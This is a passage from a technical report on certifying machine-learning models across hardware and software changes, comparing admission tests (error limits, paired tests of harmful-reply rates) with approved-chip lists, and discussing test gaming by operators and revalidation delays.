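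| DO-178C | Aviation authority | New integration tests, and new tests of any changed instructions |
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider | A new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| US medical devices (510(k)) | Manufacturer first, subject to the FDA | The tests in an approved plan, or a judgement about whether to seek new clearance |

### What a model certificate should record

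Durand and colleagues argue that an applicant should at least keep traceable records of the model (its architecture, training settings and weights) and of the test data, which a separate team withholds from the developers. They consider these records sufficient to rebuild the model and check its performance. A portable certificate must also specify the arithmetic and the software.

The table shows what the certificate could contain for the message filter from the previous section and for an imaginary chat model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, like a checksum but much harder to forge.

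| Entry | Message filter | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the graph and the FP16 weights | Hashes of the graph, BF16 weights, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and system prompt |
| Property | "Harmful" wins for every message with three or more listed threats | The rate of harmful replies is less than 0.5 points above the original rate |
| Evidence | Proof of a margin of 0.001 in exact arithmetic | 500 harmful replies to 5,000 independent test requests |
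| Arithmetic | Exact products of the stored weights, sums in any order, and an error below 0.0005 per score | BF16 inputs, FP32 totals, sums in any order |
| Software | Compiler version, and a check that the compiled program computes the same sums | Versions of the compiler, libraries and serving software, with greedy decoding |
| Chips | Any chip that meets the error limit | The original chip, and any chip that passes a paired test |
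| Expiry | New weights, or a mistake in the proof or the chip's error limit | Two years, or sooner if the model, system prompt or sampler changes or a new attack method appears |

The hashes identify the files the assessor examined, but they don't prove that the running program was compiled from those files. The operator should therefore check the files just before compiling them, keep a record of the compilation, and store a hash of the compiled program so that the server can verify it at startup. If someone converts the graph to a newer file format, the certification body will have to approve the new hash.

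The certificate also has to specify which inputs it covers. The helicopter software marks an estimate as invalid if the flight data are outside the range the engineers designed the model for. A chat model has no such clear boundary, so its certificate should describe how the assessor chose the test requests and which languages and kinds of harm they include.

For measured properties, the number of test cases needs to be justified. Valot and colleagues wanted 99 percent confidence that the estimator's average error over all flights in its intended range was within 5 percent of its average error on the test set. They calculated that this required more than 1,811 samples, and they had 2,110.

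### Two admission tests

The filter's certificate would let an assessor decide about a new chip without running the model. Suppose a future matrix unit follows the same steps as NVIDIA's current ones, adds 32 products at a time and keeps 24 binary places. The formula from the previous section gives an error limit of

**e = (4,096/32) × (33 × 2^−24 + 2^−23) = 0.00027**

This is below 0.0005, so the chip passes. A unit with the same group size that kept only 22 places would have a limit of about 0.001 and fail. The assessor would still have to check the compiled program and confirm that the chip, unlike AMD's MI250, doesn't replace very small weights with zero.

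The chat model has no useful proof, so each new chip has to take the paired test on the same 5,000 requests. Suppose 100 verdicts differ from those on the original chip. If 54 changed from safe to harmful and 46 from harmful to safe, the largest plausible rise is

**(54 − 46)/5,000 + 1.645 × √100/5,000 = 0.0049**

That is 0.49 percentage points, so the chip just passes. With 55 and 45 the result would be 0.53 points, and the chip would fail.

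By the earlier calculation, such a test with 5,000 prompts fails a harmless chip about one time in five and passes a chip that raises the true rate by half a point about one time in twenty. If an operator tries ten chips or software versions that each raise it this much and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

The certificate should therefore require operators to report every attempt. For ten planned attempts, replacing 1.645 with 2.576 in the formula would keep the total chance of a wrong pass to about 5 percent, though more harmless chips would fail. The assessor should also keep the requests secret, or an operator could adjust the software until it refused those particular requests.

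The assessor can store the model's replies from the original chip, so later comparisons do not require that chip. The assessor should also store the judge model and use it to label the old and new replies together, in case a change in the judge's hardware affects its labels.

### Approved chips or an admission test

An operator can easily check whether a chip is on the approved list, and an evaluator has examined every chip on it. But if every model must be evaluated on every chip, 50 models and 6 chips require 300 evaluations.

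An error limit greatly reduces this work for models with proofs. Each of the 6 chips needs one analysis, each of the 50 models needs one proof, and a simple calculation compares the results. That is 56 large pieces of work instead of 300, although each compiled program still needs its own check. The saving would be much smaller for language models, because each combination of model and chip needs a paired test. Running 5,000 requests may take little effort, but people also have to check some of the judge's labels.

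A list can also cause long delays. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel cryptographic module spent at least 341 days in the FIPS 140-3 process, including 250 days waiting for its review to begin. This is only one module, but it suggests that the evaluation itself may account for little of the delay.

A delay in revalidation can make users less safe. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* says that a module with a new security patch is not validated, although the unpatched version still is. A customer required to use validated modules may therefore have to choose between a known weakness and an unvalidated fix. A model certificate that named one compiler version would create the same problem after a fault like the one in XLA. An admission test could let the operator install the corrected compiler, check the model and continue.

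The two approaches also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. If a list wrongly leaves out a safe chip, the operator has to use slower or more expensive hardware. If an admission test wrongly accepts an unsafe chip, most of the harm falls on the people who use the model or are affected by it. The operator saves money when a chip passes, so it should not also choose the test requests, judge the replies and decide which attempts count. An independent laboratory could do these tasks without evaluating the whole model again.

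An admission test also detects only the problems its designers anticipated. Arithmetic tests on the AS/400 line, for example, would not have revealed missing tag bits. For claims about isolation between customers, an approved list is safer if an evaluator has studied how each chip protects memory. The list can group equivalent chips instead of naming every model. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device*, a set of standard requirements for one type of product, includes guidance on when two hardware platforms count as equivalent.

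A certificate can use both approaches. For a chat service with several customers, it could restrict the hardware to chip families whose isolation an evaluator has approved, and require a paired test before the model runs on a new chip from one of those families. A faster version of an approved chip could then enter service within days, but a chip that separates customers in a new way would have to wait for a security evaluation.
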